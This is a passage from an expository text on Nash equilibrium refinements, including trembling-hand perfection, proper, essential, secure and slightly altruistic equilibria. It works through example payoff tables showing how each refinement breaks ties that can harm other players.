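For a game in which players choose simultaneously, let σ^1, σ^2, σ^3 and so on be combinations of mixed strategies that give every pure strategy a positive probability. A combination s is a perfect equilibrium if some such sequence converges to s and, for every k, every player i and every alternative t_i,

u_i(s_i, σ^k_-i) ≥ u_i(t_i, σ^k_-i).

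Each player's strategy must therefore be a best response both to the others' intended strategies and to nearby behaviour that includes mistakes. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) describe such an equilibrium as robust to small mistakes by a player's opponents. The equilibrium doesn't have to be robust to every pattern of mistakes, because the definition requires only one suitable sequence of mistakes.

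In the voting example, suppose that everyone intends to vote for B, but each voter votes for A by mistake with probability ε. For any one voter, the other two split with probability 2ε(1 − ε). If ε is 0.01, voting for A instead of B raises that voter's expected payoff by 0.0198. Voting for A gives a gain for any small positive probabilities of mistakes, so the unanimous vote for B is not trembling-hand perfect.

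No perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy. When every combination of the others' strategies has a positive probability, a strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better has a lower expected payoff. With two players, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy, but with three or more, some undominated equilibria are not perfect.

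Unlike strict equilibrium, perfect equilibrium exists in every finite game. To see why, suppose we require players to use each of their strategies with at least some tiny probability. The restricted game has an equilibrium by Nash's fixed-point argument. As the minimum probabilities shrink to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is a perfect equilibrium.

### How perfection can select the harmful choice

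De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *Slightly Altruistic Equilibria in Normal Form Games*, give an example in which perfection breaks a tie in the harmful direction:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |

Player 2's payoff depends only on the row, so player 2 is always indifferent between L and R. Player 1 prefers T if player 2 might choose L, and is indifferent between the rows if player 2 chooses R for certain. The game has three equilibria in pure strategies:

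| Equilibrium | Payoffs | Perfect? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 3, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (T, R) | 1, 0 | Yes | No |
| (B, R) | 1, 3 | No | Yes |

Trembling-hand perfection rules out (B, R) because T weakly dominates B. If player 2 intends to choose R but chooses L by mistake with probability ε, player 1 expects 1 + 2ε from T and 1 from B. If ε is 0.001, player 1 gains 0.002 by choosing T instead of B, and player 2's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

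Perfection keeps (T, R), although both players have broken a tie there in the way that harms the other. Player 1 could switch to B and give player 2 an extra 3, and player 2 could switch to L and give player 1 an extra 2. Neither would lose anything by switching. The equilibrium isn't exposed, but only because neither player can harm the other further without lowering their own payoff. Perfection also keeps (T, L), where player 2 can still lower player 1's payoff from 3 to 1 without losing anything.

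Strict perfection, which requires robustness to every pattern of small mistakes instead of just one, would not help. De Marco and Morgan show that all the perfect equilibria of this game are strictly perfect. Player 2's mistakes always give player 1 a reason to prefer T, while player 1's mistakes never give player 2 a reason to prefer L or R.

Their next example lowers player 2's payoff from (B, L) from 3 to 2:

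| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |

The equilibria are the same as before, but now R weakly dominates L, so (T, R) is the only perfect equilibrium. Every other equilibrium, pure or mixed, is better for one player and no worse for the other. Suppose each player makes a mistake 1% of the time. Player 1 gains 0.02 on average by choosing T, because player 2 might choose L by mistake, and player 2 gains 0.01 on average by choosing R, because player 1 might choose B by mistake. By protecting themselves against each other's mistakes, they end up with (1, 0) instead of (3, 0) or (1, 3).

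These results follow because perfection compares only a player's own payoffs. A mistake by player 2 can change which row is better for player 1, so perfection takes it into account however unlikely it is. The effect of player 1's row on player 2 does not appear in player 1's inequalities, with or without mistakes. Perfection therefore gives absolute priority to protecting a player from even a tiny risk over preventing certain harm to someone else.

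A sequential example from van Damme shows that the result can also depend on whose mistakes a player worries about. Player 1 can let player 2 choose between payoffs of (1, 2) and (0, 0), or can personally choose between (1, 1) and (0, 0). If nobody makes a mistake, player 1 gets 1 either way, but player 2 gets 2 when player 2 chooses and 1 when player 1 does.

When we treat each complete plan as a single choice, the only perfect outcome is (1, 1), because keeping control and then choosing correctly guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1. Selten's definition for sequential games also allows for mistakes in a player's own later moves. If player 2 makes a mistake 1% of the time and player 1 expects to make one 2% of the time, player 1's expected payoff is 0.99 from handing over control and 0.98 from keeping it, so (1, 2) is perfect under this definition. Player 2 gets the better result only if player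 1 thinks player 2 is less likely to make a mistake, since player 2's extra payoff gives player 1 no reason to hand over control.

### Proper equilibrium

Some equilibria are perfect only because a player treats a disastrous mistake as no less likely than a harmless one. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) introduced proper equilibrium, which requires worse mistakes to be much rarer. For a small ε, suppose each player uses every strategy with positive probability. If one strategy has a lower expected payoff than another, the player uses it at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategy combinations as ε shrinks to zero. Myerson showed that every game has a proper equilibrium and every proper equilibrium is perfect, but some perfect equilibria are not proper.

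Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, works through Myerson's example:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| M | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| B | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Both players prefer (T, L), but (M, C), where each gets 0, is also a perfect equilibrium. Suppose player 2 intends to choose C but chooses L and R by mistake with probability ε each. Player 1 then expects −8ε from T and −7ε from M, so M is better. But if player 1 chooses M, R gives player 2 about 7 less than C, while L gives almost the same as C. A proper equilibrium requires R to be a much rarer mistake than L, and T is then better than M. The only proper equilibrium is (T, L).

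Properness works in this example, but the players always get the same payoff, so neither can gain or lose without the other. When their interests differ, properness may not help. In De Marco and Morgan's second game, the only perfect equilibrium is (T, R). Since every game has a proper equilibrium and every proper equilibrium is perfect, (T, R) is also proper. (T, R) is proper in their first game too, where player 1 always has a reason to play B less often than T and player 2's two columns are equally good.

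In the game with payoffs (2, 1) and (2, 0), both rows are proper equilibria. Each gives player 1 a payoff of 2, so neither has to be played with a smaller probability than the other.

### Essential equilibrium

Wu and Jiang introduced essential equilibrium in 1962, using small changes in payoffs instead of mistakes. As De Marco and Morgan define it, an equilibrium s is essential if, for every distance η > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every game whose payoffs are within δ of the original game's has an equilibrium within η of s. In other words, any game with nearly the same payoffs must have an equilibrium close to s.

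This test is much more demanding because the possible adjustments include ones that make players slightly kind or slightly spiteful. In the game with payoffs (2, 1) and (2, 0), adding a tiny amount to player 1's payoff from y makes y the only equilibrium, and adding it to the payoff from x makes x the only equilibrium. No equilibrium of the original game is close to both, so none is essential.

De Marco and Morgan's first game has no essential equilibrium either. If we add a small amount to both of player 1's payoffs in row T, player 1 always chooses T. Also adding a small amount to player 2's payoff at (T, L) then makes (T, L) the only equilibrium, while adding it at (T, R) instead makes (T, R) the only one. The same adjustments show that the second game has no essential equilibrium.

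Essentiality can even rule out harmless equilibria. In the voting example, if every voter gets a tiny bonus for voting A, the only equilibrium is the unanimous vote for A. If one voter instead gets a tiny bonus for voting B, the only equilibrium has two votes for A and one for B. A wins in both cases, but the strategies are not close to each other, so the voting game has no essential equilibrium.

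Essentiality excludes nothing in a game with only one equilibrium, because that equilibrium is always essential. Nearby games also have equilibria, and these converge to the original game's equilibrium as their payoffs approach the original ones. The mixed equilibrium of the inspection game is the game's only equilibrium, so it is essential, perfect and proper. The firm can still harm the inspector, without lowering its own payoff, by always violating the safety rule.

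If we choose payoffs at random, requiring equilibria to be perfect or essential usually rules none of them out. Van Damme reports Harsanyi's result that almost all games have only regular equilibria, meaning equilibria that move smoothly when the payoffs change slightly. Every regular equilibrium is essential, and every essential equilibrium is perfect.

Players in a regular equilibrium give positive probability to all of their pure best responses. A regular equilibrium in pure strategies must therefore be strict, so a player who deviates to harm another lowers their own payoff. In a mixed equilibrium, player j's expected payoff is an average over the pure strategies that player i mixes. Unless these all give player j the same expected payoff, at least one gives less than the average, and player i can switch to it without loss.

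Van Damme notes that the result about almost all games may have limited use for sequential games, where different plans often lead to the same ending.

### When the order of deletion matters

After we delete a weakly dominated strategy, another strategy may become weakly dominated in the smaller game. We can continue until there is nothing left to delete, but the result may depend on where we start. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, give this example:

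| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row M weakly dominates both T and B. If we delete T first, R weakly dominates L, because R is better for player 2 against B and equally good against M. Deleting L leaves payoffs of (2, 1). If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R, because L is better against T and equally good against M. Deleting R leaves payoffs of (1, 1).

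Player 2 gets 1 in both cases, so the order of deletion affects only player 1, who gets either 2 or 1. Against M, player 2 is indifferent between the columns, and the order determines which one survives. If we instead delete T and B at the same time, player 2 stays indifferent and both columns survive.

Properness doesn't rule out either equilibrium, because both (M, L) and (M, R) are proper. When player 2 is expected to choose L, B is a worse mistake for player 1 than T, so T is the more likely mistake and player 2 guards against it by choosing L. When player 2 is expected to choose R, T is the worse mistake, so player 2 guards against B by choosing R.

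The order can matter even when player 1 would never use the strategies we delete, as in this game from Hillas and Kohlberg:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| M | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better with T than with M or B in either column. If we delete B first, L weakly dominates R, and the final payoffs are (2, 0). If we delete M first, R weakly dominates L, and the final payoffs are (1, 0). Hillas and Kohlberg trace this dependence on order to a conflict between the reasons for rejecting a dominated strategy and for deleting it. We reject it because even choices that nobody expects should matter for breaking ties. But when we delete it and continue, we assume that it no longer matters, even for breaking ties.

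De Marco and Morgan's second game has the same problem. Deleting B first leaves (3, 0) and (1, 0), and player 2 is indifferent between them. Deleting L first leaves (1, 0) and (1, 3), and player 1 is indifferent. Deleting B and L together, which seems the most even-handed choice, leaves only (1, 0).

### Nice weak dominance

Marx and Swinkels solved the problem of deletion order by allowing us to delete only strategies that are nicely weakly dominated. One strategy nicely weakly dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, whenever the two give the player choosing between them the same payoff, they also give each other player the same payoff.

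In Osborne and Rubinstein's game, M nicely dominates both T and B. M and T tie for player 1 against L, where both give (1, 1), and M and B tie against R, where both give (2, 1). After we delete T, we can't nicely delete L, because L and R tie for player 2 against M, but player 1 gets 1 from L and 2 from R. Whichever row we delete first, we end up with row M and both columns. Marx and Swinkels prove that the result of nice deletion is an upper bound on what any order of ordinary deletion leaves. In this game, that result includes both (2, 1) and (1, 1).

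To see why the order of deletion no longer matters, suppose s_i nicely dominates t_i, but we first delete some of the other players' strategies. Against the strategies that remain, s_i is still at least as good as t_i. If it is sometimes better, we can still delete t_i. If it is never better, the two strategies always tie for player i and, by compatibility, for everyone else too, so keeping t_i doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Under ordinary weak dominance, they might tie only for player i, and keeping t_i could greatly change another player's payoff.

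Apt turns this kind of reasoning into a proof with Newman's lemma, a 1942 result about step-by-step procedures that always end. Such a procedure has a unique final result if any two different first steps can be continued to the same result. Deletion in a finite game always ends because there are only finitely many strategies. Apt shows that different nice deletions can be continued to the same game, provided that we also remove duplicate strategies that give everyone the same payoffs and ignore differences in the strategies' names.

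If a game satisfies transference of decision-maker indifference (TDI), all of a player's strategies are compatible with one another. Weak dominance and nice weak dominance are then the same, so the order of ordinary deletion doesn't affect the final payoffs either. The voting game is an example, because the three voters always get the same payoff as one another. We can delete votes for B in any order and A will still win.

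Without TDI, nice dominance avoids favoring one player over another by keeping a weakly dominated strategy if the choice between it and the dominating strategy can harm others when the player is indifferent. It deletes nothing in either of De Marco and Morgan's games, so (B, R) survives, but so does (T, R). It also can't exclude overbidding in a second-price auction, because two losing bids give the loser the same payoff but can make the winner pay different prices.

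Ordinary weak dominance is safest for the other players in games where a tie can't hurt them. Apt and Simon show that in a strictly competitive game, replacing a weakly dominated equilibrium strategy with one that dominates it always gives another equilibrium with the same payoffs for both players. In De Marco and Morgan's first game, replacing B with T at (B, R) also gives another equilibrium, but player 2's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

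## Secure equilibrium: no costless way to hurt the others

Trembling-hand perfection breaks a player's ties based on mistakes the others might make, regardless of how the others fare. In *Games with Secure Equilibria*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2004) include the other player's payoff in the equilibrium conditions. They assume that each player first maximises their own payoff and then, among the strategies that tie, prefers the one that leaves the opponent with the least.

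Formally, player 1 prefers the payoffs (v_1′, v_2′) to (v_1, v_2) if

v_1′ > v_1, or v_1′ = v_1 and v_2′ < v_2.

Player 2's preferences mirror these. Such preferences are called lexicographic because the second goal matters only when the first is tied, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Player 1 would not give up a billionth of a point to take a million points from player 2, but would take them if its own payoff stayed the same.

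A secure equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players with these preferences. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that we can also define it without referring to spite, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which neither player can lower the other's payoff without lowering their own. With two players, an equilibrium is therefore secure exactly when it is not exposed.

The idea comes from checking that computer systems work correctly. Engineers traditionally prove that a component meets its specification even if the rest of the system acts as an adversary. But the rest of the system usually consists of components with their own specifications, so it can be enough to prove that each component meets its specification as long as the others meet theirs. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Chatterjee and colleagues show that if two components pass this weaker test, they have strategies that meet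 both specifications, and neither can make the other fail without failing too.

We can interpret one of the paper's examples as two components that exchange a message. Component 1 succeeds if it gets an answer, and component 2 succeeds if it gets a request.

| | Answer | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Stay silent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both components succeed in the equilibrium (send, answer), but component 2 could make component 1 fail by ignoring the request, and would still succeed itself. In (send, ignore), component 1 fails whether or not it sends the request, and could make component 2 fail too by staying silent. The only secure equilibrium is (stay silent, ignore), where both fail.

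### When there is nothing left to lose

The simplest example of the problem is a game in which player 1 chooses between row x, with payoffs (2, 1), and row y, with payoffs (2, 0). If player 1 chooses x with any positive probability p, player 2's expected payoff is p, and player 1 can reduce it to zero at no cost by switching to y. Only y is secure, so the only secure equilibrium gives player 2 nothing, and this would be true even if x gave player 2 a payoff of 1,000.

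An equilibrium of a two-player game is secure only if each player's strategy is, among that player's best responses, one that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. Player 1 then can't hurt player 2 further without lowering their own payoff, and the same holds for player 2. In Nash's first table, where each player's choice affects only the other's payoff, the only secure equilibrium gives both players 0, while another equilibrium gives both 1. In De Marco and Morgan's first game, the only secure equilibrium gives (1, 0), while the other pure equilibria give (3, 0) and (1, 3).

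With private information, we can apply the same test to expected payoffs. In the concert example, the forecaster earns a flat fee, and the organiser gains 6 from going ahead in dry weather and loses 10 in rain. Suppose the organiser goes ahead with probability g after the most encouraging report and with probability h after the least encouraging one. A forecaster who sends the first report when it will rain and the second when it will be dry reduces the organiser's expected payoff to

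½ × 6h − ½ × 10g = 3h − 5g.

This is negative unless g is zero, because h is no larger than g. In equilibrium the organiser expects at least 0, because it can always cancel. So if the organiser ever goes ahead, the forecaster can harm it without lowering its own payoff. In every secure equilibrium, the organiser always cancels and gets 0, although honest forecasts would give it 3.

Giving up some payoff for security can still be reasonable, as in another game from Chatterjee and colleagues:

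| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

At (top, left) both players get 3, but either could reduce the other's payoff to 1 without lowering their own. At (bottom, right) both get 2, and a player who switched would get 1. A player who doubts the other's goodwill might well prefer a safe 2 to a 3 that depends on it. Because (bottom, right) is strict, it is secure, so the paper is mistaken in presenting this as a game with no secure equilibrium.

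### Making harm costly

An equilibrium can also be secure because the potential victim has made it costly to harm them. In the second-price auction between bidders with known values of 10 and 6, if bids are whole numbers and a coin toss decides ties, the winner could bid 7 instead of 10 and still pay only 6. If the loser then bid 7, they would win half the time and pay 7 for something worth 6 to them, an expected loss of 0.5. If they bid more than 7, they would always win and lose 1. This equilibrium is secure if only the bidders count as players, and the winner keeps the full gain of 4. However, the winner has to be sure of the other's bid, because a bid of 7 would lose to a bid of 8.

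A threat can provide similar protection. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin, 2014) describes a game in which player 1 can either stop, with payoffs of (4, 4), or let player 2 choose between (4, 3) and (3, 2). If player 2 plans to choose (4, 3), player 1 can continue and reduce player 2's payoff by a point without reducing their own. If player 2 threatens to choose (3, 2) instead, player 1 would lose a point by continuing, so stopping at (4, 4) is secure.

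If player 2 carried out this threat, they would get 2 instead of 3. Subgame perfection rules out the threat because it requires player 2 to plan to choose (4, 3). So in the only equilibrium that is both secure and subgame perfect, player 1 continues and player 2 gets 3.

### Three versions for more than two players

With three or more players, a player can switch strategies without changing their own payoff, yet hurt one opponent and help another. De Pril and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equilibrium by how they treat this case. Each is a Nash equilibrium s that meets a further condition for every player i and every strategy t_i with u_i(t_i, s_-i) = u_i(s).

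| Kind of equilibrium | Condition on the switch from s_i to t_i |
|---|---|
| Strongly secure | u_j(t_i, s_-i) ≥ u_j(s) for every other player j |
| Sum-secure | The sum of u_j(t_i, s_-i) over the other players is at least the sum of u_j(s) |
| Secure | If some other player's payoff falls, another's rises |

A strongly secure equilibrium is one that is not exposed. Every strongly secure equilibrium is sum-secure, and every sum-secure equilibrium is secure. With two players, the three conditions are equivalent.

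A strongly secure equilibrium may not exist, as in the game where player 1 chooses between the payoffs (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). But both options are sum-secure, because the other two players' payoffs sum to 2 either way.

The weakest version gives much less protection. Suppose that player 1 chooses between (1, 1000, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first option is secure even though switching to the second would take 1,000 from player 2 and leave player 1's payoff unchanged, because the switch would also give player 3 one point. Only the second option is sum-secure, since its payoffs have the lower total. If we multiplied player 3's payoffs by 2,000, which only changes their unit, the first option would be sum-secure instead.

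For games with many players, Chatterjee and colleagues formally defined secure equilibrium as the strongest version, strongly secure equilibrium, but they also stated the weakest condition and claimed that the two were equivalent. De Pril and colleagues pointed out that the two are not equivalent and used the name "secure" for the weakest version.

### When secure equilibria exist

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a secure equilibrium always exists in a large class of two-player games. In these games, the players take turns to move around a graph, possibly forever, and each either wins or loses. Either one player can guarantee that they win and the other loses, or each player has a retaliating strategy, which ensures that the opponent wins only if that player wins too. If both players retaliate, they either both win or both lose. One secure outcome is therefore at least as good for both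 players as any other secure outcome. Bruyère and colleagues extended the existence result to two-player games with numerical payoffs, such as long-run averages, although the best secure outcome need not be unique in those games.

*On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (Brihaye, Bruyère and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which each player tries to reach a target quickly. The case of three or more players was still open at the time. De Pril and colleagues then proved two existence theorems for games with perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves.

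The first theorem allows chance moves. It requires finitely many actions at each position, countably many positions, and bounded payoffs that depend very little on the distant future. To prove it, De Pril and colleagues work out the payoff each player could guarantee from every position if all the others tried to minimize it. They delete every move that lowers the mover's guarantee, recalculate the guarantees in the smaller game, and repeat. In the game that remains, every way of playing gives each player at least their guarantee.

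From these ways of playing, the proof selects one with the lowest total payoff. If a player deviates from it, the others limit the deviator to that player's guaranteed payoff, so nobody gains by deviating. If the deviator's payoff is unchanged, the deviator must have stayed within the remaining game, where no total is lower than the one selected. The others' total therefore cannot have fallen, so the equilibrium is sum-secure.

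We can try this on the Ultimatum game. Player 1 can't initially guarantee anything, because player 2 might reject any demand, so we delete none of the demands. We delete player 2's rejections of demands below 100, which would give up a positive payoff, but keep both responses to a demand of 100. Player 1 can now guarantee 99 by demanding 99, but still can't guarantee anything by demanding 100. We therefore delete every demand except 99, which leaves payoffs of (99, 1).

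The game has other secure equilibria. Any split from (1, 99) to (99, 1) is secure if player 2 plans to reject every larger demand. In another secure equilibrium, player 1 demands 100, player 2 rejects every demand, and both get nothing.

The second theorem covers games without chance moves in which payoffs take only a finite number of values, again under a mild technical condition. There can be any number of positions and actions. Let n be the number of players, d the smallest gap between two possible payoffs, and R the largest payoff in absolute value. De Pril and colleagues subtract δ times the others' total from each player's payoff, with

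δ = d/(2nR).

This makes the players slightly spiteful. The others' total payoff can change by at most 2R(n − 1), so the adjustment is always smaller than d and can break ties but never outweigh a gain in the player's own payoff. In the game with payoffs (2, 1) and (2, 0), d is 1 and R is 2, so δ is 1/8. Row x is worth 2 − 1/8 = 1.875 to player 1, and row y is worth 2. The adjusted game always has an equilibrium in which the others punish anyone who deviates, and that equilibrium is sum-secure in the original game.

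De Pril and colleagues note that the first proof also works with other continuous functions in place of the total payoff. Using the negative of the total gives an equilibrium where no player can raise the total without lowering their own payoff.

Neither theorem applies to simultaneous moves. The inspection game, for example, has no secure equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is exposed.

Making the players slightly spiteful doesn't help here. If δ is 0.01, the inspector inspects about 50.5% of the time. At that rate, a firm with the original payoffs would always comply, so this is not an equilibrium of the original game. As δ shrinks to zero, the probabilities approach those of the exposed equilibrium. The adjustment works in the second theorem because there is a smallest gap between payoffs, but when players mix, the expected payoffs of two strategies can be arbitrarily close.

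### Choosing the winners, and guarding against groups

An engineer who knows that a secure equilibrium exists still doesn't know whether there is one in which the right components succeed. Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025), in *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a secure equilibrium exists with a given list of winners and losers. The difficulty depends on the players' goals. If each player wants to visit certain positions again and again, the problem is in the class co-NP, which means that whenever the answer is no, there is a proof that a computer can check quickly. If each wants to avoid certain positions from some point on, the problem is in NP, which means that yes answers have such proofs. For a much wider range of goals, a computer can solve the problem with a moderate amount of memory, although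 it may take a very long time.

These results concern players who deviate alone. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, also consider groups. They define a strong secure equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no group can harm an outsider without lowering the payoff of one of its own members. This is different from a strongly secure equilibrium. A strong secure equilibrium doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium, because a player can have a profitable deviation that harms nobody.

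Brice and colleagues apply this to people who exchange items online without a trusted intermediary. If Alice and Bob make a single exchange, either can keep their own item after receiving the other's. But suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie keep exchanging items, and each acts as the intermediary for the other two. Charlie could help Alice cheat Bob, but Bob would then stop trading with both of them. Alice would still gain overall, but Charlie would lose Bob's future items and gain nothing, so Charlie has no reason to help.

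Finding such an arrangement is generally harder than checking one. For a standard class of goals, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) reports that deciding whether a strong secure equilibrium with given payoffs exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. For the same goals, the 2024 paper shows that checking a proposed protocol is coNP-complete and that, with a fixed number of players, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the game.

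### Immunity to any behaviour

Secure equilibrium gives no protection against players who are willing to lower their own payoff to harm others, or who do so because of a fault. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern addressed this in 2006 with a condition called t-immunity, which Halpern also describes in the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*. A combination of strategies s is t-immune if, for every group T of at most t players, every combination of strategies τ_T they could use, and every player i outside the group,

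u_i(τ_T, s_-T) ≥ u_i(s).

The condition doesn't include the payoffs of the players in T, so it covers harm to the others whether the players in T gain, lose or are indifferent. In games with private information, *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) requires the condition to hold even if the players in T tell one another their types.

Every 1-immune Nash equilibrium is strongly secure, but a strongly secure equilibrium need not be 1-immune. In the Battle of the Sexes, (F, F) is strict, but player 1 can deviate, which lowers player 2's payoff from 1 to 0 and player 1's own payoff by 2. In the Ultimatum game, player 2 can reduce player 1's payoff to zero by rejecting every demand, and player 1 can reduce player 2's to zero by demanding everything. The game's only 1-immune equilibria are therefore those in which both players get nothing.

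Immunity is easier to achieve when no small group has much power. If three voters all prefer A and vote for it, no single voter can change the result, so the equilibrium is 1-immune. It is not 2-immune, because two voters could elect B.

Abraham and colleagues combined immunity with k-resilience, which requires that no group of up to k players can gain by changing strategies together. An equilibrium is (k, t)-robust if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever any t of the other players do. The unanimous vote for A is (1, 1)-robust, because even if one voter switches to B, neither of the other two gains by switching. A (1, 0)-robust equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, as *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) points out, so Nash equilibrium provides no immunity.

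Robust equilibria are often easier to design with a mediator, a trusted party who collects the players' private information and tells each of them what to do. Abraham and colleagues proved that if there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can replace the mediator by talking among themselves and still have a (k, t)-robust equilibrium that leads to the same behaviour. Guarding against one selfish player and one unpredictable one in this way requires at least seven players.

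Full immunity is often too strict a requirement, so *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) allows the other players to lose up to a fixed amount r. In the auction where the winner bids 7, a losing bidder who is willing to lose 1 can bid 8, win the object and eliminate the winner's gain of 4. The equilibrium with the winning bid of 7 is secure, but it is immune to a deviation by a single bidder only if r is at least 4.

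## Breaking ties in the others' favour

In a secure equilibrium, players break ties against one another, so player 1 chooses payoffs of (2, 0) over (2, 1). If players instead break ties in one another's favour, player 1 chooses (2, 1).

Rusinowska considered both assumptions in *Refinements of Nash Equilibria in view of Jealous and Friendly Behavior of Players* (2002), a study of two-player bargaining. When indifferent, a friendly player chooses what is best for the other player, and a jealous player chooses what is worst. In *Altruistic Behavior and Correlated Equilibrium Selection* (2010), De Marco and Morgan credit Rusinowska as the first to use altruism to choose between equilibria.

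### Friendliness equilibrium

In *Friendliness and reciprocity in equilibrium selection*, De Marco and Morgan (2008) extended friendly behaviour to games in general. In a friendliness equilibrium, no player can raise the total of the others' payoffs by switching to a strategy that gives another Nash equilibrium. Such a switch never affects the player's own payoff, since both strategies are best responses to what the others do. In a strong friendliness equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best for the others among all of that player's best responses, including those that don't lead to an equilibrium.

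De Marco and Morgan (2008), in *Social Networks*, apply the idea to people who decide whom to contact. Suppose each of three people gets 3, plus 1 for every person they can reach, minus 1 for every link they form. A link works in both directions, whoever forms it, and people can reach each other through a third person. If nobody forms links, everyone gets 3, and nobody can gain by adding one or two. But a person who formed links to both others would still get 3, and the others would get 5 each. That network is an equilibrium too, so the empty network is not a friendliness equilibrium.

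Weak dominance gives the opposite result. Paying for one link is never worse than paying for two, and it is better if the other two people are linked to each other, so a rule against weakly dominated strategies excludes the helpful network. It keeps the empty one. (The paper says that paying for no links is weakly dominated too, but it is the best choice for someone to whom both of the others have paid for a link.)

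### Slightly altruistic equilibrium

A second approach gives each player a small real concern for the others and then lets it shrink to zero. For a small positive number ε, De Marco and Morgan replace player i's payoff with

u_i(s) + ε × (the sum of u_j(s) over all the other players j).

A slightly altruistic equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the original game that is a limit of equilibria of these changed games along some sequence of ε shrinking to zero. In the limit, players care only about themselves, but they act as if each cared slightly about the others.

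Every finite game has such an equilibrium. Set ε to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each changed game is finite, so it has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, and some of these equilibria form a sequence that converges. The changed payoffs approach the original ones as ε shrinks, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If the original game has only one Nash equilibrium, the limit is that one.

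One of the paper's examples is this game:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| B | 3, 0 | 0, −1 |

It has three equilibria in pure strategies: (T, R), (M, R) and (B, L). In (T, R), player 1 could switch to M at no cost and give player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 0. With slight altruism, the payoffs become:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2ε | 1, ε |
| M | 0, 0 | 1 + 3ε, 3 + ε |
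| B | 3, 3ε | −ε, −1 |

Player 1 now prefers M to T when player 2 chooses R, and player 2 prefers L to R when player 1 chooses T. So (T, R) is no longer an equilibrium, while (M, R) and (B, L) still are. De Marco and Morgan conclude that these two are the slightly altruistic equilibria in pure strategies.

However, (T, R) returns as a limit if the players can mix. When ε is 0.01, the changed game has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses T about 99.7% of the time and M otherwise, and player 2 chooses R about 98.5% of the time and L otherwise. The small chance of L makes T more attractive to player 1, which exactly offsets player 1's concern for player 2. Likewise, the small chance of M makes R more attractive to player 2, which exactly offsets player 2's concern for player 1. As ε goes to zero, so do both chances, and the equilibrium approaches (T, R), in which player 1 breaks a tie in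 the way that harms player 2.

### The Friendliness Property

A refinement has what De Marco and Morgan call the Friendliness Property if every equilibrium it keeps is a friendliness equilibrium. Slight altruism does not guarantee this, since (T, R) is slightly altruistic but is not a friendliness equilibrium. It also lacks the property in the game where trembling-hand perfection selected payoffs of (1, 0) over two better equilibria, because all three are slightly altruistic and not all of them are friendliness equilibria. If players cannot mix, slight altruism always has the property in finite games, but there may then be no equilibrium.

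De Marco and Morgan prove that the property holds with mixed strategies under a condition called pseudo-monotonicity. For a finite game, we can state it in terms of the players' gains. Take two combinations of strategies, s and t, and let G(s, t) be the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone from their strategy in s to their strategy in t. The condition is that

if G(s, t) ≤ 0, then G(t, s) ≥ 0, for every s and t.

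To see why this is enough, let t be any equilibrium of the original game and σ an equilibrium of the changed game. Nobody gains by switching from t, so G(t, σ) is at most zero, and the condition says that G(σ, t) is at least zero. So if we count only their own payoffs, the players would not lose on balance by switching from σ towards t. But σ is an equilibrium of the changed game, so they cannot gain on balance once we include their concern for others. Switching towards t therefore cannot help the others on balance, and this remains true in the limit.

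Nash's first table, where each player's choice affects only the other's payoff, meets the condition because all the gains are zero. It has exactly one slightly altruistic equilibrium, in which both players get 1.

The condition rules out many ordinary games, although De Marco and Morgan describe it as quite weak. No game with two strict equilibria, such as the Battle of the Sexes, satisfies it, because G is negative in both directions. The condition also fails in a game that they present as satisfying it, which has pure equilibria (T, L), (T, R) and (B, R) with payoffs (3, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 3). At (B, R), both players are indifferent to switching towards (T, L), but at (T, L), player 1 would lose 2 by switching to B.

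The property itself does hold in that game, where the only slightly altruistic equilibria are (T, L) and (B, R). One favours player 1 and the other player 2. De Marco and Morgan suggested in 2010 that a mediator could choose between them at random. With equal chances, player 1 would have an expected payoff of 2 and player 2 an expected payoff of 1.5.

### Minimally altruistic Nash equilibrium

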